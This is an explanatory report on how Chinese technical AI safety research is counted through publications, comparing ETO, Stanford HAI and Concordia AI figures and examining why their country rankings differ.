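# Chinese Technical AI Safety Research, Measured Through Publications

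## What is counted and how a paper count is made

Technical AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing unintended or serious harm. The field is young and has no agreed boundary. Organisations in mainland China, most of them universities, publish a good deal of this research. Analysts usually study its volume, topics and influence through bibliometrics, which means counting publications, authors and citations.

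Two published counts of AI safety research put different countries ahead, but both can be correct because they use different collections of papers, define safety differently and cover different years. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tracks research trends in a dashboard called the Research Almanac. The dashboard's safety page, ETO's *AI safety*, counts 11,829 articles from the United States and 6,772 from China for 2019–2024, a US lead of about 75%. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) surveys the whole AI field every year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 812 papers on "responsible AI" from China in 2025 and 394 from the United States, a Chinese lead of about two to one.

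### Four kinds of research

Alignment research tries to make a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. For example, if a shop owner asks an AI assistant to raise the shop's online rating, an aligned assistant would give advice on better service rather than invent reviews. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

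Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Suppose a model scores well at sorting photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. A researcher who examines its internals might find that it reacts to the ruler doctors place beside moles they already worry about, which the score alone would not reveal. Some counts group this work with the broader topic of explainability, which includes tools that only give users a reason for each decision. Stanford HAI's example is a fraud detector that shows investigators the main features behind each alert and gives merchants a plain-language explanation of why a transaction was flagged.

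Robustness is a model's ability to keep working correctly when inputs are unusual or deliberately chosen to make it fail. As an example of unusual inputs, Stanford HAI describes a chain that sells food and forecasts customer demand with several models, some of which are used in bad weather or on the day of a concert. Research on deliberate attacks includes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants during training and later triggers with a particular input.

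Frontier evaluation means testing advanced models for dangerous abilities or tendencies, such as help with weapons, deception or self-replication. Before release, for example, testers might ask a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas at home and grade how much the answer would help a novice.

These areas differ greatly in size. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract. The papers had been accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them, from all countries, as safety papers. Interpretability was the largest area with 657, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. Another 286 were on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only 55 were on evaluating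 dangerous capabilities. Conference papers probably understate that last area, since much safety work appears in preprints, reports and blog posts.

### The five steps of a count

Anyone who counts safety papers has to choose a collection of papers, decide which are about safety, assign each to one or more countries, set a time period, and compare the results. Each step involves a judgement that the final number does not show.

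The collection can be very large or quite small. ETO's Merged Academic Corpus, the database behind the Almanac, holds more than 280 million scholarly articles, according to its *Documentation*. The Almanac keeps only those with an English title or abstract. Stanford HAI used a much narrower set, the papers accepted at six leading AI conferences. Conferences are selective (the three in the LessWrong post accept between 20% and 30% of submissions), so a conference count leaves out most of the ordinary output that a big database includes. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, compiled a list for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) of preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. Such a list can show growth and topics within China, but it contains no American papers for comparison.

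Deciding which papers are about safety is the hardest step, and the teams did it differently. ETO began with a written definition, published in *How we define AI safety tools*. A paper qualifies if its main subject is making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, revising the definition as they went. The team then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and on clues such as publication year, and kept those that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they picked out. The team used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it over every English-language AI article in the corpus. Some of the classifier's picks are wrong, and ETO asks readers to treat the totals as estimates.

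Stanford HAI searched for keywords instead. According to the appendix to its report, people checked the hits for the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest from title and abstract. Its keyword lists cover fairness, privacy, security and transparency but omit "alignment", so a paper on alignment training is counted only if it contains a listed word, such as "safety". Concordia AI was stricter about the kind of model and counted only papers on frontier AI, which it defines as the most capable general-purpose models of the day plus narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as tools for biological design. It says this rule excludes many safety papers that experiment on smaller models.

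Each paper is then assigned to a country, usually by the author's affiliation, which is the organisation the author lists on the paper. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac gives the example of a professor at the University of Texas who later moves to the University of Tokyo. Her Texas papers still count for the United States and her Tokyo papers count for Japan, regardless of her nationality. When a paper has authors in more than one country, ETO uses whole counting, which gives each country full credit. A paper with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo therefore adds one to the US total and one to Japan's. Fractional counting would divide the credit, for instance two thirds to the United States and one third to Japan. Stanford HAI's figures also seem to include some double credit, because its ten leading countries and territories, with Hong Kong listed separately from China, add up to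 1,811 papers for 2025, while the conferences accepted only 1,521 responsible AI papers that year.

The effect of the credit rule is easiest to see in counts for organisations. In the LessWrong post, Google DeepMind has 42 safety papers if only the lead organisation gets credit, and 107 if every author's organisation does.

The choice of years affects the comparison because the two countries' output is growing at different speeds. In ETO's data, China's yearly number of safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, and the US number grew by 66%. Counting only a recent year is therefore more favourable to China than counting a longer period. In Stanford HAI's figures, China leads for 2025 alone, but the United States leads for 2019–2025 as a whole. At least part of the conflict between the two headline results comes from this difference in the years counted.

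The last step is the comparison, and totals are only one option. An analyst can also ask what share of the world's safety papers a country produced. ETO puts the US share at 21% and China's at 12%, but both are somewhat too low, because articles with no information on the authors' countries still count towards the world total. A different kind of share measures emphasis. Relative specialisation is the share of a country's AI papers that are about safety, divided by the same share for the world:

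relative specialisation = (country's safety papers ÷ country's AI papers) ÷ (world's safety papers ÷ world's AI papers)

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of AI research worldwide in 2018–2023. A country where safety makes up 3% of AI research would therefore score 1.5 on this measure. A country at 1% would score 0.5, even if it produced so much AI research that it published more safety papers than any other country.

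Citations are the other common measure. Analysts either take the average number per paper or look only at highly cited papers, which ETO defines as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. Comparing papers from the same year is fairer because older papers have had more time to be cited.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and general harm and "security" for protection against an attacker. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. The Chinese name of a draft national standard for generative AI contains 安全 twice, and CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, renders it once as part of "Cybersecurity" and once as "Safety". CSET's summary describes the standard's main aim as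 stopping AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party objects to, from pornography to criticism of its rule. Little of the standard concerns hacking or loss of control.

A search of a Chinese-language database for 人工智能安全, "AI *anquan*", therefore returns papers on models that deceive their users alongside papers on stolen training data and forbidden content. An English search for "AI safety" returns a narrower set, so comparing the two totals would make China's safety research look larger than it is. To separate the topics, somebody has to read the abstracts or add narrower search terms.

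Translators now mostly avoid choosing between "safety" and "security". The newsletter ChinAI called its translation of a Chinese research institute's report *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, and Concordia AI also writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. For its list of papers, though, Concordia AI had to decide which topics to include. It excluded the protection of model files, data and buildings. It included the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. It also included robustness to adversarial attack, which a Chinese or an English reader could just as well classify as security.

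English speakers also blur the line between "safety" and "security." *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes technical and policy communities that use the two terms interchangeably, and notes that the International AI Safety Report counts malicious use as a safety matter. Stanford HAI includes both words in a single keyword list, so its search will find a Chinese author's paper whichever word the English abstract uses. The double meaning of *anquan* therefore does little to distort that count, but it is a much bigger problem in searches of Chinese journals or the titles of Chinese research grants.

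### The institutions behind the papers

A few Chinese institutions appear in nearly all of this material. Tsinghua University in Beijing has several safety groups and is the centre of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Even the association's phone number and address are at Tsinghua (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Peking University, also in Beijing, is home to the alignment researcher Yang Yaodong and to a laboratory that has decoded what language models represent about people's beliefs. Fudan University in Shanghai contributes mainly through its natural language processing group, which has worked on watermarks for AI-written text and on the safety of models that use software tools. A professor at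 Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AI Security Lab worked with an international team on the risks of AI agents in science.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, ranks third in the world in ETO's list of organisations by number of safety articles, behind Carnegie Mellon University and Tsinghua. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, builds safety tests such as SALAD-Bench, which includes questions on biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a national standards group on AI safety, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*.

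Concordia AI matters here mostly because it counts other people's papers. Its staff member Kwan Yee Ng describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance. It also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and in July 2026 it released a new edition of its survey of Chinese safety work, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Much of what English-language readers know about individual Chinese safety groups comes from these surveys. Concordia AI wants the field to grow, so its lists of papers are more reliable evidence than its judgments of their quality.

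## Counts from a large database of scholarly articles

ETO's Research Almanac is the broadest of the counts, covering journal articles, conference papers and preprints worldwide. Its pages on safety and on AI as a whole use the same database, so a reader can calculate the share of each country's AI research that is about safety.

ETO builds the underlying corpus from five sources: The Lens, a commercial database; OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large open catalogues; the preprint server arXiv; and Papers with Code, a site for machine-learning research. The same paper often appears in several of them, so software compares titles, abstracts, authors and references and merges matching records. A preprint and its later conference version should therefore count once. To find a paper's country, ETO looks up each author's organisation in a public register and uses its own model for organisations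 the register lacks. It has no country for 28% of the organisations in the corpus. The Almanac's English-language filter also excludes much of what appears only in Chinese journals.

### Countries and organisations, 2019–2024

The latest edition, from 2026, covers six years. These are the five leading countries in the table by the Emerging Technology Observatory:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth from 2019 to 2024 |
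|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |

China published the second-most safety articles, more than Germany, the UK and Canada combined. India's growth rate is so high because it published very few safety articles in 2019.

The table gives six-year totals and growth rates but no yearly counts, so the gap in any one year can only be estimated. Growth of 365% means that China published 4.65 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, while the United States published 1.66 times as many. The ratio of American to Chinese articles therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 over those five years. If both countries grew at a steady yearly rate, American output rose from about 1,500 articles to 2,500 and Chinese output from about 460 to 2,100, which would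 have reduced the ratio from 3.3 to 1.2. At the same rates, China would have moved ahead in 2025, the year it also leads Stanford HAI's conference count.

Growth was probably not that steady, since ETO noted an especially big jump in the world total in 2023. If most of China's increase came in the last year or two, China could already have been level or ahead in 2024. ETO also warns that, as a rule of thumb, the most recent two years in the corpus may be materially incomplete.

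Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles of any organisation, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has 452, Stanford 445 and the University of California, Berkeley 412. Google appears to be seventh with 363, and Georgia Tech, the Technical University of Munich and Microsoft complete the top ten. Tsinghua and the Academy together account for at most 16% of China's safety articles, so most of the country's output comes from institutions outside the top ten.

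The ten companies with the most articles include three Chinese firms: Tencent with 162, Alibaba with 125 and Baidu with 76. The three together published about as many as Google.

ETO tested its classifier on articles that staff had labelled by hand. About 73% of the articles it marked as safety research were correctly marked, and it found about 80% of the articles staff had labelled as safety research. Mistakes that affect both countries' safety articles equally would leave the ratio between them unchanged. If the classifier instead wrongly includes the same share of each country's other AI articles, it inflates the Chinese total more, because China publishes far more AI research.

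### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

ETO has published three editions of its safety figures. The first, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017–2022, and the second covered 2018–2023. When compared, they seem to show a steep American decline.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles worldwide | 30,000 | 45,000 | 56,000 |
| US share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
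| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| US articles | 12,000 | 13,500 | 11,829 |
| Chinese articles | 3,600 | 5,400 | 6,772 |

The country totals in the first two columns and the world total in the last are derived from ETO's rounded percentages, so they are approximate. They are still accurate enough to show that something other than research output changed.

The third edition drops 2018 from the years covered by the second and adds 2024. American output was growing, so the American total should have gone up. Instead it fell by about 1,700 articles, so ETO's data for the years in between must also have changed.

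In 2025 ETO began assigning affiliations with its own matching system instead of using the data that came with its sources. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, this added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, corrected earlier errors, and lowered some publication counts. ETO also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of the publications in the corpus, though it found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the third edition uses the corrected data.

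The earlier fall in the American share, from 40% to 30%, probably also overstates the real decline. The first two editions share five of their six years, but replacing 2017 with 2023 added about 15,000 articles to the world total and only about 1,500 to the American total. For that to reflect real output, the American share of new safety research would have had to drop sharply within about a year. Missing country data more likely explain at least part of the fall, because information about the newest articles reaches the corpus late. The same problem would lower China's measured share, so its real share may have grown even though the measured figure stayed at 12%.

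Some of the American decline could still be real. The figures for all AI research offer a rough check, since they come from the same corpus and went through the same corrections. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the American share of all AI articles at 18% in its first edition and 14% in its third. If the American share of safety research had shrunk in proportion, it would have fallen from 40% to about 31%, but ETO now reports 21%. Either safety research has spread to other countries faster than AI research as a whole, or safety articles are more likely to lack affiliations. The ten leading countries' totals add up to about 57% of the world's safety articles, compared with about 70% of all AI articles, which fits both explanations.

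The rankings of organisations have the same weakness. ETO's second edition ranked Google first and Tsinghua fifth, with no other Chinese institution in the top ten. In the next edition, Google is apparently seventh and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is third. Research output rarely changes that fast, but a new way of matching names can move a large institution several places because the corpus does not group the parts of an organisation under its parent. "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services", for example, can count separately.

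### How much of each country's AI research is about safety

China ranks second in AI safety research but first in AI research overall. For 2019–2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory counts 459,932 AI articles from China, a quarter of the world total, and 261,681 from the United States. By these counts, safety makes up 1.5% of Chinese AI research and 4.5% of American.

Worldwide, about 3% of AI articles are on safety. ETO's percentages imply a total of roughly 1.84 million AI articles, of which about 56,000 are on safety. Both earlier editions gave the share as 2%, but the actual increase is smaller than that suggests, because the first edition's totals of 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million come to about 2.5%.

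Relative specialisation divides each country's share by the world's:

United States: (11,829 ÷ 261,681) ÷ (56,000 ÷ 1,840,000) = 4.5% ÷ 3.0% ≈ 1.5

China: (6,772 ÷ 459,932) ÷ (56,000 ÷ 1,840,000) = 1.5% ÷ 3.0% ≈ 0.5

An American AI article is about three times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety. This ratio is more reliable than either score alone because it does not depend on the world total, which cancels out when one score is divided by the other. Other countries' scores vary just as widely, from 1.3 for Germany and about 1 for the UK to 0.5 for Japan and 0.4 for India. China's score is close to those of Japan and India, two other large Asian producers of AI research.

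The first edition's figures give a similar score for China (12% of safety articles divided by 25% of AI articles, or 0.48) and a much higher one for the United States (40% divided by 18%, or 2.2). Like the drop in the American share, the drop in the American score from 2.2 to 1.5 is hard to interpret because it compares two versions of the data. Safety's share of each country's AI research has changed less. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* used an early release of the first edition and reported this share as 5% for the United States and 1% for China.

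In the latest edition, which uses one version of the data throughout, safety's share of Chinese AI research more than doubled between 2019 and 2024. Chinese safety output grew 4.65-fold while overall Chinese AI output grew 2.19-fold. In the United States, safety's share rose by about 23%. If growth was steady, safety rose from roughly 0.9% to 1.9% of Chinese AI research and from 4% to 5% of American AI research. China's six-year average of 1.5% therefore understates its recent share.

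A low score can also reflect how much other AI research a country publishes. China publishes a lot of applied work, which lowers safety's share of its AI articles. State Grid, the national electricity company, has more AI articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's table than Meta does. The gap with the United States is narrower among organisations that do similar work. Safety makes up 4.1% of Tsinghua's AI articles, which is close to the American average, and 4.8% of Tencent's, compared with 7% of Microsoft's. The share at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is 1.9%.

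The United States also scores high and China low on topics other than safety. ETO attributes 21% of articles on AI and medicine to the United States and 15% to China. Dividing these figures by each country's share of all AI research gives scores of 1.5 and 0.6, nearly the same as for safety. For autonomy, which covers self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines, the scores are 1.3 and 0.8, even though China publishes slightly more articles on this topic than the United States. China's low score on safety therefore seems to partly reflect its AI researchers' broader focus on other topics. ETO found that they focus more than American researchers on robotics and especially on computer vision.

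### The 2022 study of research clusters

Before the Almanac existed, CSET tried to find safety research by looking at which papers cite one another. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used CSET's Map of Science, which sorts the scholarly literature into clusters based on citations. They searched for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a safety keyword, such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning". They found 42, many of them on unrelated subjects such as spelling correction or electronic health records. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and narrowed them to the eight in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

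The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, estimated at under 1% of AI research. Three clusters with 6,154 papers dealt with robustness, mostly to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Two clusters with 5,004 papers dealt with interpretability. The other three, with 4,039 papers, covered reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from human feedback or demonstrations. Much of the reward learning research came from robotics and had little to do with safety.

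Toner and Acharya charted the countries' output without giving percentages. The United States led in all three areas. In robustness, Chinese output grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. In interpretability, China was far behind, and the European Union came a close second to the United States, possibly because its 2016 privacy law raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. In reward learning, Chinese output grew substantially between 2015 and 2019, and China reached third place, behind the European Union.

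The study has one advantage over the Almanac because CSET's corpus at the time still included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals. Toner and Acharya also searched with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no additional clusters. They concluded that Chinese researchers either published such work in English or cited enough English-language research to fall into the same clusters. The check was informal and would have missed safety papers scattered through clusters on other subjects.

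## Counts of papers accepted at leading AI conferences

ETO's figures stop at 2024 and include work of very uneven quality. Stanford HAI counts only papers that passed peer review at six leading conferences, and its latest figures cover 2025. That year, China went from having less than half as many papers as the United States to more than twice as many. Such a large change in one year could reflect a real shift, a change in method or a mistake.

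### Papers and countries, 2024 and 2025

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, covers the general AI conference AAAI and the machine-learning conferences ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. It also covers two specialised conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency). It uses a keyword search to find papers on responsible AI, a category much broader than technical safety.

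The search found 1,278 papers in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025, an increase of 19%. Security and safety was the largest of the four topics in 2025, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). The topic counts add up to 1,756, more than the total number of papers, because some papers belong to more than one topic. Stanford HAI gives country figures only for all four topics together, so they do not show which country leads in security and safety, the topic closest to technical safety.

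Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) gave lower 2024 figures for the United States and China than the following year's chapter did.

| Country or territory | 2024, as published in 2025 | 2024, as published in 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| Singapore | 39 | not given | 112 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | not given | 103 |
| Hong Kong | 46 | not given | 98 |
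| Germany | 80 | not given | 68 |
| Canada | 55 | not given | 54 |
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

In the newer figures, the United States accounts for 62% of the 2024 papers and China for 25%. In 2025, the US share was 26% and China's was 53%. Singapore and the UK had about 7% each, and Hong Kong had 6%.

These shares can add up to more than 100% because a paper can count for several countries. In 2025, at least 290 credits were for a paper's second or additional country. The figures do not show how many papers count for both China and the United States.

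### What changed between the two editions

Both editions give the same number of papers for each year from 2019 to 2024. Stanford HAI therefore seems to have kept the same papers for 2024 and credited more of them to the United States and China, raising the American figure by 18% and the Chinese one by 20%. The methods appendix in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) does not mention this revision or give a rule for assigning papers to countries. The chapter refers readers to a map for the 2024 figures, but the map shows only totals for 2019–2025.

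Better affiliation data could have caused the revision. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, studied 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, another general AI conference. Existing databases lacked some of the papers or their authors' affiliations, so the researchers used software to extract affiliations from the PDF files. The software sometimes missed or garbled a name, and a second program matched only 22,408 of the 25,581 different affiliation texts to a register of research organisations. Better tools would find more affiliations in the same papers, which would raise the country totals.

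Stanford HAI documented one change in how it checks the results of its keyword search. People checked every paper for the 2025 edition, while a language model did part of the checking for the 2026 edition. The keyword lists and the totals for earlier years stayed the same, which suggests that the new procedure affected only papers from 2025. It may have included some papers that a person would have rejected, or excluded some that a person would have accepted. But it would have had to exclude American papers and include Chinese ones on a huge scale to produce the reversal, and nothing about the procedure suggests that it would.

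### Could the reversal be a mistake?

Neither edition reports an error in the country figures, and other publications, including CIW's newsletter article *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, repeat them without questioning the sudden change. The figures are still suspect because the American one fell by exactly half, from 788 to 394, while the total number of papers grew. The chapter also wrongly calls security and safety the fastest-growing topic, although by its own figures that topic grew by 23% and privacy by 33%.

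The 2025 chart may have the labels for China and the United States swapped. Correcting them would give fairly ordinary increases, from 788 to 812 for American papers and from 322 to 394 for Chinese papers.

Another possibility is that the revised 2024 figures belong to 2025. The United States' 788 papers and China's 322 are 52% and 21% of the 2025 total. The two countries had the same shares of the 2024 total in the earlier edition, so these figures would be plausible for 2025 if little changed that year.

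The map provides a test of both ideas. It groups countries by their total for 2019–2025, and its highest band runs from 2,101 to 3,900 papers. In the 2025 edition, the American total for 2019–2024 was 3,158. Adding the published 394 papers for 2025 gives 3,552, or 3,671 with the revised figure for 2024, and both totals fit the band. With 812 American papers in 2025, the total would be at least 3,970, and with 788 it would be 3,946, both above the band. The test assumes that the map and the bar chart use the same data and that Stanford HAI did not lower the American figures for earlier years.

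The other countries' figures are also hard to explain by a simple swap of the China and United States labels, which would not have affected them. Singapore's count nearly tripled and Hong Kong's doubled between the 2025 edition's figures for 2024 and the new figures for 2025. Australia rose from at most 31 papers in 2024, when it was outside the top ten, to 84 in 2025. India and Japan dropped out of the top ten.

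A change in how Stanford HAI credits papers to countries could have affected many countries at once. The ten leading countries and territories had 1.04 credits per paper for 2024 in the 2025 edition, and 1.19 for 2025 in the 2026 edition. Using the revised American and Chinese figures for 2024 raises that year's ratio to 1.18, almost the same as for 2025. This suggests that Stanford HAI used the same procedure for the revised 2024 figures and the 2025 figures, which would make them comparable.

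The exact halving is probably a coincidence, since the Chinese figures have no such simple ratio and an error that would halve only one country's count is hard to imagine. On this evidence, China probably led in 2025, but the two-to-one margin is much less certain. If ETO's growth rates were extended by a year, the two countries would be about level in 2025.

### Real changes that could have contributed

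The number of responsible AI papers at the six conferences rose by 19% between 2024 and 2025, even though the share of accepted papers on responsible AI fell at five of them and barely changed at ICLR. The conferences must therefore have accepted more papers overall. If Chinese institutions wrote most of the additional papers, their responsible AI count would have risen even if their researchers were no more interested in the subject.

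Growth of this kind can explain a Chinese gain but not an American loss, because the conferences had more places to offer. The number of responsible AI papers without an American affiliation rose from 490 to 1,127, while the number with an American affiliation fell by 394. Stanford HAI does not publish submissions by country. The American fall could mean that researchers submitted fewer papers, had more of them rejected, or wrote on other topics.

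Shifts between conferences could also matter, since each attracts a different mix of countries. The largest documented shift was at AAAI, where responsible AI fell from 13.4% of accepted papers to 8%. This probably worked against China, because Chinese institutions have long been prominent there. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's ranking of universities by the number of papers they wrote with companies at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023, eight of the top ten are in mainland China. (The researchers count nine, but they include Nanyang Technological University, which is in Singapore.) Such joint papers made up only 9% of the total, so the ranking is an incomplete guide to who publishes at AAAI.

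Lower migration is another possible cause. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), another chapter of the same report, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in the last year alone. But the country still has more AI talent than any other, and fewer new arrivals would reduce its output only gradually. None of these causes comes close to explaining why American papers fell by half in a year.

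### Is China's lead specific to responsible AI?

China's 53% share of responsible AI papers would simply reflect its overall strength in AI research if it also had about 53% of all papers accepted at the six conferences. The chapter on responsible AI does not give China's share of all accepted papers, so its figures cannot show whether this is the case.

The conference counts allow a rough check against ETO's database, where China's relative specialisation in safety is 0.5. China must have scored higher than that at these conferences in 2025, because with 53.4% of the accepted papers in Stanford HAI's safety topic, it would have needed about 107% of all accepted papers to score 0.5. If its share of all accepted papers was 70%, its score was about 0.8, and if it was 40%, about 1.3. Either score would make Chinese research at selective conferences look more focused on safety than Chinese AI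 research in general, although Stanford HAI's topic is broader than ETO's, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

Stanford HAI calls the reversal "sharp" but consistent with China's lead in AI publications and citations. That lead makes it less surprising that China came first, but it does not explain the timing. China already published far more AI research than the United States in ETO's data for 2019–2024, yet American institutions still had about two and a half times as many responsible AI papers at these conferences in 2024. China's share of the most-cited AI papers has also grown more slowly than its share of responsible AI papers, which rose by 28 percentage points in one year. Stanford HAI credits China with 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

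### What acceptance by a conference shows

Expert reviewers have judged each accepted paper worth publishing, and Chinese and American authors at the same conference face the same review process. The count is therefore a better guide to competent research than a total from a large database, which counts a NeurIPS paper and an unreviewed preprint equally. If China's rise in ETO's data consisted mostly of weak papers, China would be unlikely to do well at these conferences. Its 812 papers are good evidence that many Chinese groups produce responsible AI research of international standard, whatever the exact ratio to the United States.

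Acceptance is still a crude measure. A paper that was barely accepted counts as much as one that changes the field. The count also doesn't include how many papers each country submitted, so a country can rise in the ranking by doing better work or by submitting many more papers.

Counting only six conferences leaves out important work. Stanford HAI notes that its privacy figures are probably too low because some privacy papers go to specialised venues such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Its figures for research on attacks against AI models are probably too low for the same reason. None of the six conferences specialises in computer vision, where Chinese researchers are especially active, so the count may miss much Chinese work on the robustness of image recognition.

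The keyword search also misses relevant papers at the conferences it covers. FAccT is entirely about fairness, accountability and transparency, yet the search classed only 67% of its 2025 papers as responsible AI. If the search misses the same share of relevant papers elsewhere, the true totals are about 50% higher. This would bias the comparison between countries only if the search misses a larger share of one country's papers than another's, for instance because researchers there work on different topics.

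Conferences can change the count by changing their programmes. AAAI's 2026 meeting in Singapore had a special track on AI alignment, which is listed in *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a page of the computer science bibliography dblp. A track like this may attract papers that would otherwise have gone to a conference outside the six. Any country whose researchers use it heavily could then rise in the next count without doing more safety research.

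## Hand-compiled lists and the growth of frontier risk research since 2023

Databases and conference counts mix research on the dangers of the most capable AI models with work on fairness, privacy and image recognition. Concordia AI's hand-compiled list covers only frontier models. Chinese output on that list grew about eightfold, from roughly 7 papers a month in 2023 to 57 in April 2026. Some of these papers deal with catastrophic risks such as self-replication, deception and help with weapons. Research on language models in general also expanded in those years, so the growth may not mean that Chinese researchers became more interested in safety.

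### How Concordia AI compiles its list

A paper counts only if it has a substantial Chinese contribution and studies a frontier model. An attack on a chatbot like GPT-3.5 would meet the second condition, but the same attack on a small image classifier would not.

Concordia AI sorts the papers into six research directions. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, these follow classifications by Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Four of the directions are alignment, robustness, interpretability and evaluations. The fifth, systemic safety, covers wider dangers such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes, along with countermeasures such as watermarks. The sixth, other monitoring, includes finding backdoors and checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

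Concordia AI also identifies "key research groups" by looking at the last two or three authors of each paper. In computer science, the last author is usually the senior researcher who guided the work. A group makes the list if at least one member appears in those positions on three or more frontier safety papers. This method finds sustained research programmes but misses occasional contributors. For example, a department where ten professors each supervised two such papers would have no group on the list.

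### From 6 papers a month to 57

| Period | Papers per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Concordia AI's average |
| November 2023 to spring 2024 | nearly 15 | Concordia AI's average |
| All of 2024 | 18 | Concordia AI's average |
| Mid-December 2024 to November 2025 | about 37 | estimate from the size of the database |
| April 2026 | 57 | single month |

The first two figures come from the spring 2024 report. In that report, alignment was the most common research direction, and work on the interpretability of frontier models was scarce. That scarcity is partly due to Concordia AI's selection rule, because researchers often do interpretability work on smaller models. Interpretability was the largest area in the LessWrong count of conference papers, which has no such rule.

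At the end of 2024, Concordia AI found that alignment and robustness still dominated, although interpretability had grown in both number and share of papers. Seventeen papers that year had "agent" in the title, a term for an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools. The monthly number of papers stayed fairly steady throughout 2024, and Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off after the surge that followed ChatGPT.

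That suggestion turned out to be wrong. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) announced the next edition of the survey, covering May 2024 to June 2025, and the list kept growing quickly. At the average rates for 2023 and 2024, it would have held about 270 papers by mid-December 2024. By November 2025 it held more than 700, according to the Concordia AI newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). On that estimate, the list grew by about 430 papers in eleven and a half months, or 37 a month, twice the rate of 2024.

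Concordia AI released the latest edition on 14 July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives its main figures as 57 papers in April 2026 and about 36 in June 2025, an increase of 58% in ten months. Single months can be misleading because researchers often post preprints around conference deadlines. But the June figure is close to the estimated average for 2025, so the rise since then is probably real, even if April was unusually busy.

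The number of key groups is a poorer guide to growth. Concordia AI named 13 groups in October 2023 but only 11 in May 2024, because it had raised its threshold to three papers within about a year. It named 24 in December 2024. The list then covered 20 months, up from 13, so if Concordia AI applied the threshold to the whole period, some groups would have qualified only because they had more time to publish. The 2026 edition names 28 groups. The list had grown so much by then that an unchanged threshold should have added far more than four groups, so Concordia AI probably made it stricter again.

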